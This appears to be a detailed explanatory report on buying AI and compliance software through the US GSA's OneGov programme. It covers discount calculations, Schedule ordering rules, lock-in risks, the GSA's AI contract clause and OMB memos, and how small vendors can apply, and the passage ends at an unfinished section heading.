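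| Schedule price ($340,000) | $204,000 | $76,000 (27%) |
| What the agency already pays ($280,000) | $168,000 | $112,000 (40%) |

OneGov discounts start from different prices. Google's first offer, on its Workspace office software, was 71% off the Schedule price at the time, according to MeriTalk. ServiceNow's was up to 70% off the list price (GSA, 2025). The percentages are similar, but Google's discount came on top of any reduction GSA had already negotiated. Adobe's offer is 70% off "standard pricing", which GSA does not define in its OneGov list.

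A discount of "up to" some percentage can also turn out to be much smaller. The data company Snowflake offers up to 50% off computing but guarantees only 20%. An agency that budgeted for 50% off and got 20% would pay 60% more than it planned.

(US)AI's list price is a particularly uncertain base for a discount because the company sells mainly to government and may have few commercial customers who pay that price. The company could also raise the list price during the offer. A 10% rise would increase the discounted price in the table's first row from $240,000 to $264,000, even though the percentage discount stayed the same. The quote should therefore give the price in dollars for each year.

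The best comparison is probably the price list in (US)AI's own Schedule contract, GS35F002DA, if Archangel is on it. An agency can also ask for a quote through Carahsoft. The State Department's $4.4 million order is a poor guide because it may have covered staff as well as software.

Buyers should match part numbers and contents before they compare prices, because two entries that look like the same licence may be different products. Jamison (2026) reports in *GSA OIG Flags FAS Product Data Gaps in Pricing System* that the GSA's inspector general found discrepancies in manufacturer names and part numbers, and concluded that the GSA lacked effective ways to keep the product data in its pricing systems accurate.

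### A three-year example

The prices in this example are hypothetical and don't come from (US)AI. An agency wants a licence from January 2027 to December 2029. A vendor's list price is $400,000 a year, or $33,333 a month. The vendor offers 40% off until September 30, 2028, so the agency pays $20,000 a month for 21 months and a higher price for the remaining 15. A competitor offers an equivalent product at a steady 25% off the same list price.

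| Offer | First 21 months | Last 15 months | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% off, then list price | $420,000 | $500,000 | $920,000 |
| 25% off throughout | $525,000 | $375,000 | $900,000 |
| 40% off, then a Schedule price of $340,000 a year | $420,000 | $425,000 | $845,000 |

If the price returns to the list price, the 40% discount averages 23% over three years, and the offer costs $20,000 more than the competitor's steady 25% discount. If the price returns to the Schedule price, the offer costs $55,000 less than the competitor's. The two offers cost the same when the later price is $384,000 a year, which is 4% below list, so a concession of just over 4% on the renewal price would make the 40% offer cheaper.

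The answer also depends on how long the agency keeps the software. By the end of September 2028, the agency with the 40% discount has paid $105,000 less than it would have paid the competitor. After that, it pays $8,333 a month more, so its savings run out in October 2029. An agency that expects to need the software for only two years should take the larger discount, even with no promise about renewal.

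Delay is expensive because the discount ends on a fixed date. If the agency starts its three years in July 2027, it gets only 15 discounted months and pays $1 million in total. With a steady 25% discount, it would still pay $900,000.

### What to settle before signing

The agency should get the renewal price in writing, ideally as an option to extend the licence at that price. If the company won't set a price for late 2028, the agency can ask for a ceiling, such as the current Schedule price.

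It should also ask whether the discount applies only to licence months up to September 30, 2028, as in the example, or to any order placed by then. If the discount covers a full 12-month licence ordered before the deadline, the agency in the example could place discounted orders in January 2027 and January 2028. It would pay the list price only in 2029, for a total of $880,000, and the 40% offer would cost less than the competitor's.

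OneGov suppliers have set different time limits on their discounts. Box's were valid for a 12-month term. According to a Carahsoft purchase guide, both "offer and access" under Anthropic's original $1 deal would expire after September 30, 2026, so agencies that signed up later got less time for the same price.

A minimum purchase can cancel out a discount. Suppose the $400,000 licence covers 500 users at $800 each, and the agency needs only 200. The agency would pay $240,000 a year at 40% off with a minimum of 500 users, but $120,000 at 25% off with no minimum. With the larger discount, it would pay $1,200 for each person who needs the software, 50% above the list price.

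The same calculation should include the costs of set-up, including connecting Archangel to the agency's systems, and of exit. When the agency leaves, it will need to export its compliance evidence and written statements in a format another product can read. The contract should state who handles the export, what it costs and how long the agency can access its data after the licence ends.

The last item is whether pilot fees count towards a licence. Suppose the agency in the example runs a pilot from January to March 2027 for $60,000, the same price as three months of the discounted licence. Its three-year cost stays at $920,000 if the company treats the pilot as a separate sale, but falls to $860,000 if the company credits the fee. The agency should agree on the credit before the pilot begins, because the company has less reason to offer it afterwards.

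### How other OneGov discounts compare

The other OneGov prices give a rough idea of what "significant" might mean. This table covers security products, CORAS and the two AI companies with new agreements.

| Offer | Discount | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable, cloud security | 65% | March 31, 2027 |
| Google, security suite | 59% on average | December 31, 2026 |
| Palo Alto Networks, network and cloud security | Up to 60% | January 31, 2028 |
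| Everfox, file security | 50% off list price | September 30, 2027 |
| CORAS, GARY Insight | 80% | September 30, 2027 |
| CORAS, GARY Execute | 40% | September 30, 2027 |
| OpenAI | 50% off usage | December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| (US)AI | "Significant" | September 30, 2028 |

If (US)AI's discount turns out to be 20%, a buyer can bargain by pointing out that other security companies in the programme give 50% or more. A 20% discount could still give a fair price, since a company with a modest list price has less room to cut it. (US)AI's offer lasts longer than the other security offers in the table, which makes it easier to plan around.

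CORAS is the closest match to (US)AI in size and type of customer. Its larger discount applies to GARY Insight, which produces reports and dashboards, and its smaller one to GARY Execute, which runs automated workflows. GSA did not say in its announcement which price either discount is taken from. If both products had a list price of $100,000, an agency that moved from Insight to Execute would go from paying $20,000 to paying $60,000. A buyer should ask whether all the components of (US)AI's platform get the same discount.

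OpenAI's renewed offer has terms that a (US)AI buyer could ask for. According to GSA, it runs for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum order and no commitment to spend. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post based on GSA documents, lists further terms, including a review after one year and "most-favored pricing" protection, which generally means the seller must match any better price it gives a comparable customer. For a buyer who does not know what other agencies pay (US)AI, that protection could be worth more than a few extra percentage points of discount.

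### What happened when the cheap AI offers ran out

Agencies got little notice of what would replace the nominal prices from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all due to end on September 30, 2026.

| Company | Original price | What followed | When the news came |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage from October 1 | 20 days before the old price ended |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | Extension to October 31, then 40% off usage | 13 days before the first deadline, 4 days before the second |
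| Google | $0.47 per agency | Extension to November 15, then to February 28, 2027 | Second extension posted 2 days after the deadline |

*Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that Anthropic's one-month extension appeared in a website update. Google's second extension came the same way. Google's offer expired on a Sunday, and the GSA updated its site the following Tuesday, according to Will. An agency that depended on Google's service had no public assurance over that weekend that the price would continue.

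The change from a flat fee to metered use can be expensive. Suppose an agency's 2,000 employees each use $20 worth of OpenAI's service a month at full price. The agency, which used to pay a dollar, would pay $240,000 a year at half price.

The percentage also leaves out a waived fee. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported that OpenAI is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. For the same 2,000 employees, the waiver is worth $360,000 a year, more than the $240,000 saved through the 50% discount. A (US)AI buyer should likewise ask about every fee, including any charge for AI usage on top of the licence.

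Usage charges are also hard to forecast. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that vendors do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, says a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost. With a fixed licence fee, a (US)AI customer would not have to forecast usage charges until the discount ends.

### What the GSA's savings figures count

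The GSA presents OneGov's discounts as large savings for taxpayers. Its *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* credits 20 agreements with that sum. *Mike Lynch* (Edwards, 2026) gives the estimate as $1.2 billion in mid-July 2026, and *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reports over $1.6 billion four weeks later. In September the GSA put the savings at $1.68 billion.

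The GSA does not explain in any of its announcements how it calculates these figures or why the total rose by about $400 million in four weeks. New orders, late reports from suppliers or a change in method could each explain the rise. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), from a website that explains AI, describes the AI savings as the GSA's own unaudited calculation against list prices. The GSA has not confirmed this, but its published numbers are consistent with it.

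The GSA credits AI tools with $1.4 billion in savings, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees covered, for services that agencies got for a dollar or less. Nearly all of the $400 must therefore be an estimate of what the access would otherwise have cost. Agencies saved that money only if they would have bought the same access for the same people at that price, which is unlikely for 3.5 million people. The GSA also does not report how many of these employees use the tools regularly.

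The remaining $280 million or so probably contains more real savings, because it includes discounts on software that agencies already bought, such as Microsoft's and Adobe's. That sum is less than 0.3% of one year's federal spending on information technology. Amazon's credits can also reduce bills that agencies would have paid anyway. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the federal health insurance programmes, was the first agency to use the credits, according to FedScoop.

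An agency can avoid the same confusion in its own budget. In the first example above, 40% off the list price "saves" $160,000 a year, but the agency's bill falls by only $40,000. An agency that has never bought the software would report the same $160,000 saving while spending $240,000 more than before.

### Introductory prices and lock-in

Critics worry that agencies will come to depend on cheap software and then have to pay whatever the supplier charges. This is called lock-in, and it happens when leaving costs more than staying. In the three-year example, an agency facing the full list price in October 2028 could save $125,000 over the last 15 months by moving to the competitor. But if new connections, retraining and data transfer would cost $150,000, the agency is better off staying.

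Federal purchasing rules cover a related practice called "buying-in", in which a company bids below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss through later changes or follow-on contracts. Agencies usually guard against this by getting prices for as much of the future work as possible at the start. A low price alone doesn't show buying-in, since another copy of a finished program costs little to supply.

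In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026), a reporter at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compares the AI offers with "free" upgrades that technology companies gave the government after cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Dudley argues from that experience that such offers have a cost later.

Suppliers also learn how agencies use their products during a discount period. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected AI companies to set renewal prices by analysing usage under the promotional offers. A supplier with usage records can see which agencies would find it hardest to leave. An agency should keep its own records, so that it knows at least as much about its use as the supplier does when they negotiate.

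The GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. It says agencies can still choose other products and manufacturers still compete, as do the firms that install their software. Laura Stanton, then acting head of the GSA's purchasing arm, said the first AI deals let agencies try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

The GSA is right that nothing in OneGov forbids an agency to switch, but its reply leaves out the cost of switching. The 2026 renewals partly support both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic did not return to full price, and neither requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can reduce its use or leave without a penalty. But agencies that had built their work around a one-dollar service had only days or weeks to find money for a metered one.

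(US)AI's discount carries less risk of a sudden price jump if it is an ordinary percentage and not a nominal price. Losing one agency could also hurt a company this small, which gives a customer some bargaining power at renewal. But Archangel would hold an agency's compliance records, which become harder to move as they accumulate. An agency should therefore test exporting its records during the pilot and get a competing quote by early 2028, so that it has time to leave before the discount ends.

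## Placing an order and setting the AI terms

A OneGov price does not exempt an order from competition. According to GSA's FAQ, agencies must still follow the rules for Schedule orders in Subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook. They have to get quotes, document their choice and meet any approval rules of their own.

### Which version of the rules applies

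The FAR is partway through an overhaul. In April 2025 President Trump ordered that it keep only provisions that are "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, explains in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO)* that the government is publishing replacement text for each part as a "deviation", which agencies can use before the formal rules change.

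Each agency adopts the new text itself, so wording can differ between agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, adopted 14 parts in November 2025, including the one on small businesses. According to its *FAR Class Deviation 2026-01 Amendment 2* (2026), HHS updated its small-business text in March 2026, after the GSA shut down a reporting system.

Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026 with four proposed rules, and comments were due a month later, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026). The rules cover subjects including competition, acquisition planning, contract terminations and protests (Law360). Proposed rules are not binding, so contracting officers should work from the deviations their agency has adopted until final rules take effect. The GSA was still directing OneGov buyers to FAR 8.4 in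 late August 2026.

Under the established Schedule procedures, the amount of competition depends on the value of the order.

| Total value of the order | Usual procedure |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Order from any Schedule contractor, with no competing quotes |
| $15,000 to $350,000 | Compare at least three Schedule contractors, using price lists or quotes |
| Above $350,000 | Post the request on eBuy, the GSA's online quote system, or send it to enough contractors to expect three quotes; also ask for a lower price |

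An inflation adjustment raised these dollar limits from $10,000 and $250,000 on October 1, 2025. The officer should confirm the limits and the wording before starting.

### A $240,000 order, step by step

Suppose an agency wants a year of compliance software, and a OneGov vendor's discounted price is $240,000. The quotes below are invented.

1. Define the need. The agency should describe the job and not the brand, for example "check 60 named controls every day on 400 unclassified systems". If it asks for Archangel by name, it has ruled out every competing product and must justify doing so.

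2. Confirm eligibility and the current offer. OneGov terms can change within weeks, as OpenAI's did in September, so a (US)AI buyer needs a dated quote that gives the contract number.

3. Seek quotes. At $240,000, the agency has to consider at least three Schedule contractors. (US)AI may be the only one selling Archangel, so the other two quotes will probably be for rival products. A quote from Carahsoft under SEWP V would not count as one of the three, because SEWP V is not part of the Schedule.

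4. Compare. The OneGov vendor quotes $240,000 with set-up included. A second vendor quotes $225,000 plus $30,000 for set-up, and a third quotes $190,000 for a product that checks only half of the required controls. The OneGov vendor is the cheapest of the two that can do the job, even though its licence price is the highest.

5. Document the choice. The file should record which contractors the agency considered, what it is buying, the price, and why the cheapest quote lost. Two or three paragraphs may be enough for an order of this size.

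6. Issue the order. It should include the contract number, the products, the discounted price in dollars, the dates and any AI terms that the Schedule contract lacks.

Options count towards the order's value. If the agency adds a second-year option at $240,000, the total is $480,000, and it has to use the procedure for orders above $350,000 from the start. The option is still worth adding if it locks in the renewal price. An order that includes the vendor's staff may need a written statement of work and a formal request for quotes, even below $350,000.

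A $12,000 pilot would fall under the lowest limit, and the agency could pay for it with a government purchase card. The agency is not allowed to split a larger purchase into small orders to avoid competition.

Agencies short of purchasing staff can get help from the GSA's Office of Centralized Acquisition Services with planning, drafting the request for quotes and placing the order.

### Reserving an order for small businesses

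Under the established rules, the contracting officer decides whether to reserve a Schedule order for small businesses. An officer who reserves the order asks only small Schedule contractors for quotes. An agency could do this to have (US)AI compete against firms of its own size, but that would exclude products from larger companies such as ServiceNow.

An agency does not need to reserve an order to meet its small-business target, because an order that (US)AI wins in open competition also counts toward it. Officers should check their agency's current text, because GSA describes some traditional set-aside structures as "evolving".

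### Limiting an order to one source

The established rules give three grounds for considering only one Schedule contractor above the $15,000 limit:

- The need is urgent and compelling, and competition would cause unacceptable delay.
- Only one contractor can meet the need, because the product or service is unique or highly specialised.
- The work logically follows an earlier Schedule order that the agency placed under the normal procedures, without limiting it to one source.

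An expiring discount is unlikely to count as urgent, since the agency has known the end date from the start. It is also hard to defend the claim that only Archangel can meet the agency's need when other companies sell compliance software.

The third ground matters most for pilots. If an agency gives (US)AI a pilot without considering other vendors, it cannot later use that order to justify buying the full licence without competition. The agency would do better to hold one competition for a pilot with an option to buy the licence. The option's price would count towards the total value.

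For an order between $15,000 and $350,000, the officer records in the file the reason for limiting competition. Larger orders need a formal written justification, and the higher the order's value, the more senior the official who has to approve the justification.

### Letting a contractor place the order

An agency can let one of its contractors buy at the OneGov price. For example, a firm that runs an agency's security operations might need Archangel to do the work. According to the GSA, FAR Part 51 allows the agency to write a letter authorising the firm to order from GSA sources if the order supports a government contract and the agency finds it to be in the government's interest.

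The letter should say what the contractor may buy, up to what amount and until when, and who keeps the licence and the compliance records when the contractor leaves. Otherwise the agency's security history could end up in another company's account.

### How the GSA's AI clause took shape

The GSA has written contract terms for AI under the number 552.239-7001. It published two drafts before it issued the final text in late September 2026, and industry objected to both.

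The first draft came out on March 6 as part of a planned update to Schedule contracts. It would have given the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred suppliers from using government data to train models, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). The GSA first allowed two weeks for comments, then extended the deadline to April 3.

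A narrower draft followed on June 17. It added protection for trade secrets, limited some of the contractor's costs, and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before the government ended a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). But its duties still extended to model developers, operators, integrators and service providers that might have no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, 2026).

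More than 75 comments arrived by the August deadline. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia, Palantir and Microsoft were particularly worried about open-source models and models made by third parties. Nvidia objected that contractors would have to stop using free models whose publishers may never see government data and could not meet the clause's conditions. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, worried that it would have to answer for models it does not control. It asked the GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency had no authority to issue it. BSA, a software trade association, thought companies that only provide a service built on a model probably could not comply.

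The final text answers some of these objections better than others.

| Objection to the June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|
| Nvidia: model publishers would take on duties for data they never handle | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Palantir: platforms would answer for other companies' models | The main contractor is still responsible, but need only use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors |
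| Palantir: the GSA lacks the authority | The GSA went ahead |
| Industry coalition: contractors cannot force suppliers to disclose each step a model takes | Contractors summarise only the steps that the system records |
| Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman: "government usage context" needs a definition | The clause now defines it |
| Civil liberties groups: the "unbiased AI principles" are a key concern | The GSA cut the list of principles, but some related duties remain |

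The GSA adopted a rule close to Nvidia's comment that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Palantir got less of what it asked for, because a company that builds on someone else's model is still responsible to the government for the result.

Most of the people quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) welcomed the final version but still had reservations. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement. Ross Nodurft of the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several parts could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir and Nvidia did not respond to questions, and Microsoft declined to comment.

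### What the clause requires

The clause covers purchases in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and handles government data. These can include chatbots, AI agents and document tools with a built-in LLM. It does not apply if the contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems, or if the agency neither needs nor uses the product's LLM features, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

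Archangel probably falls under the clause because its Creator AI module drafts written statements, and Carahsoft says the product works with AI agents. But (US)AI has not said publicly which models it uses, so a buyer should ask which of the four modules contain an LLM and who made each one.

#### Data use

Government data includes what staff enter into the system and what the system produces for them. The contractor may let companies that provide hosting, support, security or maintenance access this data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The clause takes precedence over any conflicting standard terms from the vendor, including terms that users accept by clicking a button.

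The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing out of public view. For example, a log might show that an agency's security staff asked Archangel about the same server 300 times in one night. Even without the text of the questions, an outsider could guess that the agency had suffered a breach. The definition includes records that reveal such information only in combination, so a vendor cannot assume that a log is harmless just because each line is harmless on its own.

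When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete government data and provide written documentation of the deletion, unless the government instructs otherwise in writing. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that this includes backups, search indexes and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any model fine-tuned for the government. An agency should export its compliance records before requesting deletion.

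#### Disclosure

The contractor must provide a summary of the steps the system took, the models it sent requests to, the sources it retrieved, and any access by human reviewers. This requirement covers only steps that the system performs and records. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". For Archangel, the summary might show that the software read a list of departures and an account list before it marked a control as working, but it would not prove that the software reached that result because of those records.

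Several other duties have time limits.

| Event | Contractor's duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Material violation of the clause | Tell the contracting officer | 72 hours |
| Change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate | Describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and the harm found | 7 calendar days after identifying the change |
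| Contractor replaces a major version of a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side | At least 30 calendar days |
| Contractor replaces a minor version | The same | At least 15 calendar days |
| Another company retires the model | Pass on the notice, and make best efforts to provide access to the successor | 5 business days after receiving the notice |

The seven-day notice period starts only when the contractor identifies a change, so an agency could use a weakened model for weeks before hearing about it. An agency that reruns a fixed set of test cases every week could find the problem sooner.

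#### Open-source models

The clause defines three kinds of open AI. A fully open model has its design, weights, code and training data available for inspection. An open-weight model has published weights, but neither its training code nor its data is published. An open-LLM component is open-source software used as part of an LLM.

The clause includes requirements about the origin, ownership and foreign control of AI. The main contractor does not have to pass these on to the makers of fully open models or open-source components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models. Many popular free models, including the leading Chinese ones, are open-weight. A publisher that never handles government data is probably not a subcontractor under the clause, so the missing exception may matter little to the publisher. A vendor that uses an open-weight model should still find out who made it before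 offering it to an agency.

#### "Unbiased AI"

A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The June draft of the clause included the principles and banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Under the final version, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model put accuracy and objectivity first when a user asks for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

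The terms keep some of the earlier approach. A contractor must, on request, supply documents and test methods related to the principles, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worries that officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Anex-Ries sees a similar risk in the wording on accuracy, but a smaller one than in the drafts.

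The risk is lower for compliance software because its work has little to do with politics. The duty to acknowledge uncertainty could still be useful. If Archangel has no current account data, for example, it should report that a control's effectiveness is unknown instead of giving the control a high score.

#### Testing, suspension and liability

The government may run automated tests on the version of the product that its own staff use, so a vendor cannot satisfy the clause with a separate demonstration version. The contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for these tests. The government may also suspend its use of the model at any time. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. A small vendor should ask whether the agency will keep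 paying during a suspension.

If the government ends an order because the contractor broke its terms, the contractor may have to pay the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25% of the order's value. For a $240,000 order, the limit is $60,000.

### Does the clause bind (US)AI?

The clause was probably not in (US)AI's contract when the deal became public, but it may be there now. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and Konkel reported the deal four days later without giving an award date.

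Whether new clauses apply depends more on the date of the solicitation, the GSA's invitation to make an offer, than on the date of the award. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a memo from the GSA's senior procurement executive, sets out the general rule that new clauses apply automatically to solicitations issued on or after the effective date. Contracting officers may add them to earlier solicitations or existing contracts, but a contractor with an existing contract should get something of value in return.

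| How the GSA made the deal | Was the clause included from the start? |
|---|---|
| New contract, with a solicitation issued on or after October 19 | Yes |
| New contract, with an earlier solicitation | Only if the officer added it |
| Discount added to (US)AI's existing contract, GS35F002DA | Only if the officer added it at the same time |

The first case is unlikely, because the GSA would have had only four days to invite an offer, negotiate and sign. The Schedule also has a standing solicitation. McCarter & English's *Total GSA Schedule Makeover* (2025) explains that the GSA updates it through a "refresh", which changes the terms of all Schedule contracts together. The GSA planned to add the AI clause in Refresh 34 on November 6, two weeks after Konkel's article.

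Existing contractors have to accept a refresh before it changes their contracts. When the GSA planned to issue the March draft as a refresh, the law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors that they would have 60 days to accept and should negotiate any changes first. If the GSA issued Refresh 34 on schedule with the same period, (US)AI has until January 5, 2027, to accept. In the meantime, two companies selling similar software through the Schedule could have different AI terms.

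A buyer can ask (US)AI for its latest contract modification and check whether it includes clause 552.239-7001. If the clause is missing, the agency can ask the company to accept similar terms in the order, as long as they don't conflict with the Schedule contract. The clause may change again, because the GSA still has to put it through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments.

### What the White House requires of the agency

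The agency has its own duties even if (US)AI's contract doesn't include the clause. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets rules for how agencies buy AI. Its main memo on the subject, M-25-22, is from April 2025 and applies to purchases that began after about the end of September that year. The memo is also the basis for the GSA's clause, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

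Under M-25-22, an agency's contract must bar the vendor from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. It must also specify who owns the data and the results, and protect the agency against lock-in, for example by letting it move its data to another product. Agencies should buy American AI where they can. The memo does not cover AI in national security systems, so State's order for classified networks may have been exempt.

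A companion memo, M-25-21, adds safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that recommends closing an old account is unlikely to be high-impact, but an agency should reassess if Archangel could change settings by itself on systems that run, for example, a dam or an air traffic network.

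A third memo, M-26-04 of December 2025, turned the "unbiased AI" order into purchasing rules. An agency buying an LLM has to ask for at least four things:

- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, system or data, often called a model card
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

A company that builds on someone else's model can usually get the second from the model's maker.

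### What a small vendor needs from its model supplier

A ten-person company might sell a compliance product that sends agency records to a large AI company's model. The small company holds the Schedule contract, so it is accountable to the government. The AI company is a subcontractor under the clause because it handles government data. The small company has to pass the relevant terms on to the AI company and keep evidence of having vetted it.

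| What to get from the model supplier | Why the vendor needs it |
|---|---|
| Written acceptance of the data terms, including for usage logs | The vendor must show that its subcontractors comply |
| Notice of any breach of those terms within 24 hours | The vendor has 72 hours to tell the government |
| Prompt notice of changes in the model's behaviour | The vendor has to report harmful changes, and may not notice them itself |
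| Early notice of a model's retirement, and access to its successor | The agency needs time to test the replacement |
| Records of which model answered and whether a person reviewed the data | The vendor has to summarise these steps where the system records them |
| Permission for automated government tests | The supplier's terms or usage limits could block them |
| Written confirmation of deletion, including caches and backups | The vendor must document deletion when the contract ends |
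| Test methods and documents on accuracy and bias | The government can ask for them |

A vendor may have little time to switch models when an AI developer retires one. Zava reports that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire one of its Claude models on November 30, 61 days later. A vendor using that model for an agency covered by the clause would have had until October 7 to pass on the notice. To let the agency compare the old and new models for 30 days, the vendor would have needed a working version of its product on the new model by October 31. The clause does not guarantee this 30-day comparison when another company retires the model, but an agency could reasonably ask for it.

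The large supplier may refuse to sign special terms for a vendor this small. The vendor could then buy the same model through a cloud provider that already accepts federal terms, or run an open model on its own servers. If it uses its own servers, no outside model company sees the data or decides when to switch the model off, but the vendor has to pay for the hardware, secure it and do the testing itself.

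If a disclosure feature required by the clause does not exist when the GSA awards the contract, the vendor may use an interim method while making best efforts to build the feature. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had asked the GSA to phase in the whole clause, but the GSA made it mandatory for new solicitations three weeks after issuing it. A small company should therefore get its supplier's answers before making an offer.

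## How another small software firm can get a OneGov agreement

To join OneGov, a small software company needs a way to sell through the GSA's Schedule and a discount that the GSA will accept. The GSA has published a procedure for getting both. The main obstacle is that the GSA gives priority to companies that already sell a lot to the government. It has set no date for considering companies with federal sales below $10 million a year.

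### The application, step by step

1. Read the OEM Engagement Package. This guide sets out who is eligible, what to submit and how the GSA evaluates offers. It is on the website of the GSA's IT Vendor Management Office, whose director leads the OneGov team.

2. Check eligibility. The company has to be able to maintain a Schedule contract, and should compare its federal sales with the tiers described below. The GSA also asks every interested company to fill in an industry questionnaire, including those not ready to make an offer.

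3. Get a Schedule contract, or arrange to use another company's. An applicant reads the Schedule's solicitation, picks the product categories it wants to sell in, and submits a proposal. Winvale, a consultancy that sells help with these proposals, calls the process "lengthy and complex". A maker without its own contract can go through an authorised contract holder, usually a reseller, but then it does not have a direct contract.

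4. Complete the product spreadsheet. It covers every product in the offer and its SKU, the code that identifies one version of a product. The codes should match those on the Schedule price list, so that buyers can compare prices.

5. Submit the offer. The company fills in an online form and attaches the spreadsheet, a short company overview, a list of the main products it already sells to federal agencies, and its proposed prices or discounts. The GSA also reviews the company's current contracts and its compliance with federal cybersecurity standards.

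6. Negotiate. The GSA invites the companies it selects to "structured discussions". It does not promise to accept any offer or to reply by a particular date, so a small company should not hire staff on the expectation of a deal.

### What the GSA looks for in an offer

In December 2025 the GSA published seven criteria for limited-time offers.

| Criterion | What the GSA wants | Consequence for a small company |
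|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Products that are on sale now and broadly used | A new product with one or two customers may not qualify |
| Individual products | A separate offer for each product or service | A bundle needs splitting up |
| Eligibility | A discount open to all customers, on new or existing contracts and orders | Current customers can ask for the lower price |
| Best available | A discount at least as large as any other now available | The company's best existing deal sets the minimum discount |
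| Cost savings | Projected savings that are clear and easy to understand | The offer should show prices in dollars before and after the discount |
| Duration | Validity to September 30, 2027 or later, ideally for the rest of the current administration | The company may have to hold its discount until January 2029 |
| Relationship | Preferably a direct relationship with the vendor | An offer through a reseller is possible but less attractive |

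The GSA does not define "broadly used", so an applicant with few customers should ask whether it qualifies before preparing an offer. An offer that starts in January 2027 and ends on the minimum date, September 30, 2027, would last only nine months, and a longer one is more likely to interest the GSA. Konkel reported that (US)AI's discount will last until September 30, 2028, a year past the minimum.

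Together, the rules on eligibility and best available discounts can be expensive for a company. Suppose it has three agency customers, each with licences listed at $1 million a year. One pays $900,000, another $850,000, and the third negotiated a price of $600,000. The OneGov discount would have to be at least 40%. If all three then paid $600,000, the company's revenue would fall from $2.35 million to $1.8 million.

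A fourth agency paying $600,000 would more than replace the lost $550,000 if serving it cost nothing. If each new agency costs $200,000 a year to support, the company needs two to come out ahead. It should do this calculation before making an offer, because OneGov does not guarantee new orders.

In Washington Technology's *GSA's OneGov strategy won't be a one-hit wonder, officials say* (2025), Kyra Stewart of GSA's IT Vendor Management Office asked companies for direct agreements and for discounts across their whole catalogues rather than on a single product. A small company with two products can do this more easily than a large one with thousands.

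### The four tiers

The GSA ranks software and cloud companies by how much the government spends on their products each year and how many agencies buy them. It counts only the 24 large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990.

| Tier | Federal spending | Agencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than $500 million | All 24 |
| 2 | $200 million to $500 million | At least 18 |
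| 3 | $50 million to $200 million | At least 10 |
| 4 | $10 million to $50 million | At least 5 |

In December 2025 the GSA was focusing on Tier 1 and still deciding when to engage companies below Tier 4. All four tiers are for companies with FedRAMP-authorized cloud products and exclude software that agencies run on their own machines. The GSA has been more flexible in practice, since its August 2026 list includes such software from Elastic and Cohesity.

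The GSA does not appear to have changed the tiers since. They were still in use in February 2026, when the Wisconsin Procurement Institute promised that its *OneGov IT Webinar Industry-Focused* would teach companies about the "tiered engagement model" and where they might fit. In September, Laura Stanton of the GSA invited more AI companies to explore OneGov agreements. Her invitation suggests that the programme is open to newcomers, but it does not replace the tiers.

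#### Where (US)AI fits

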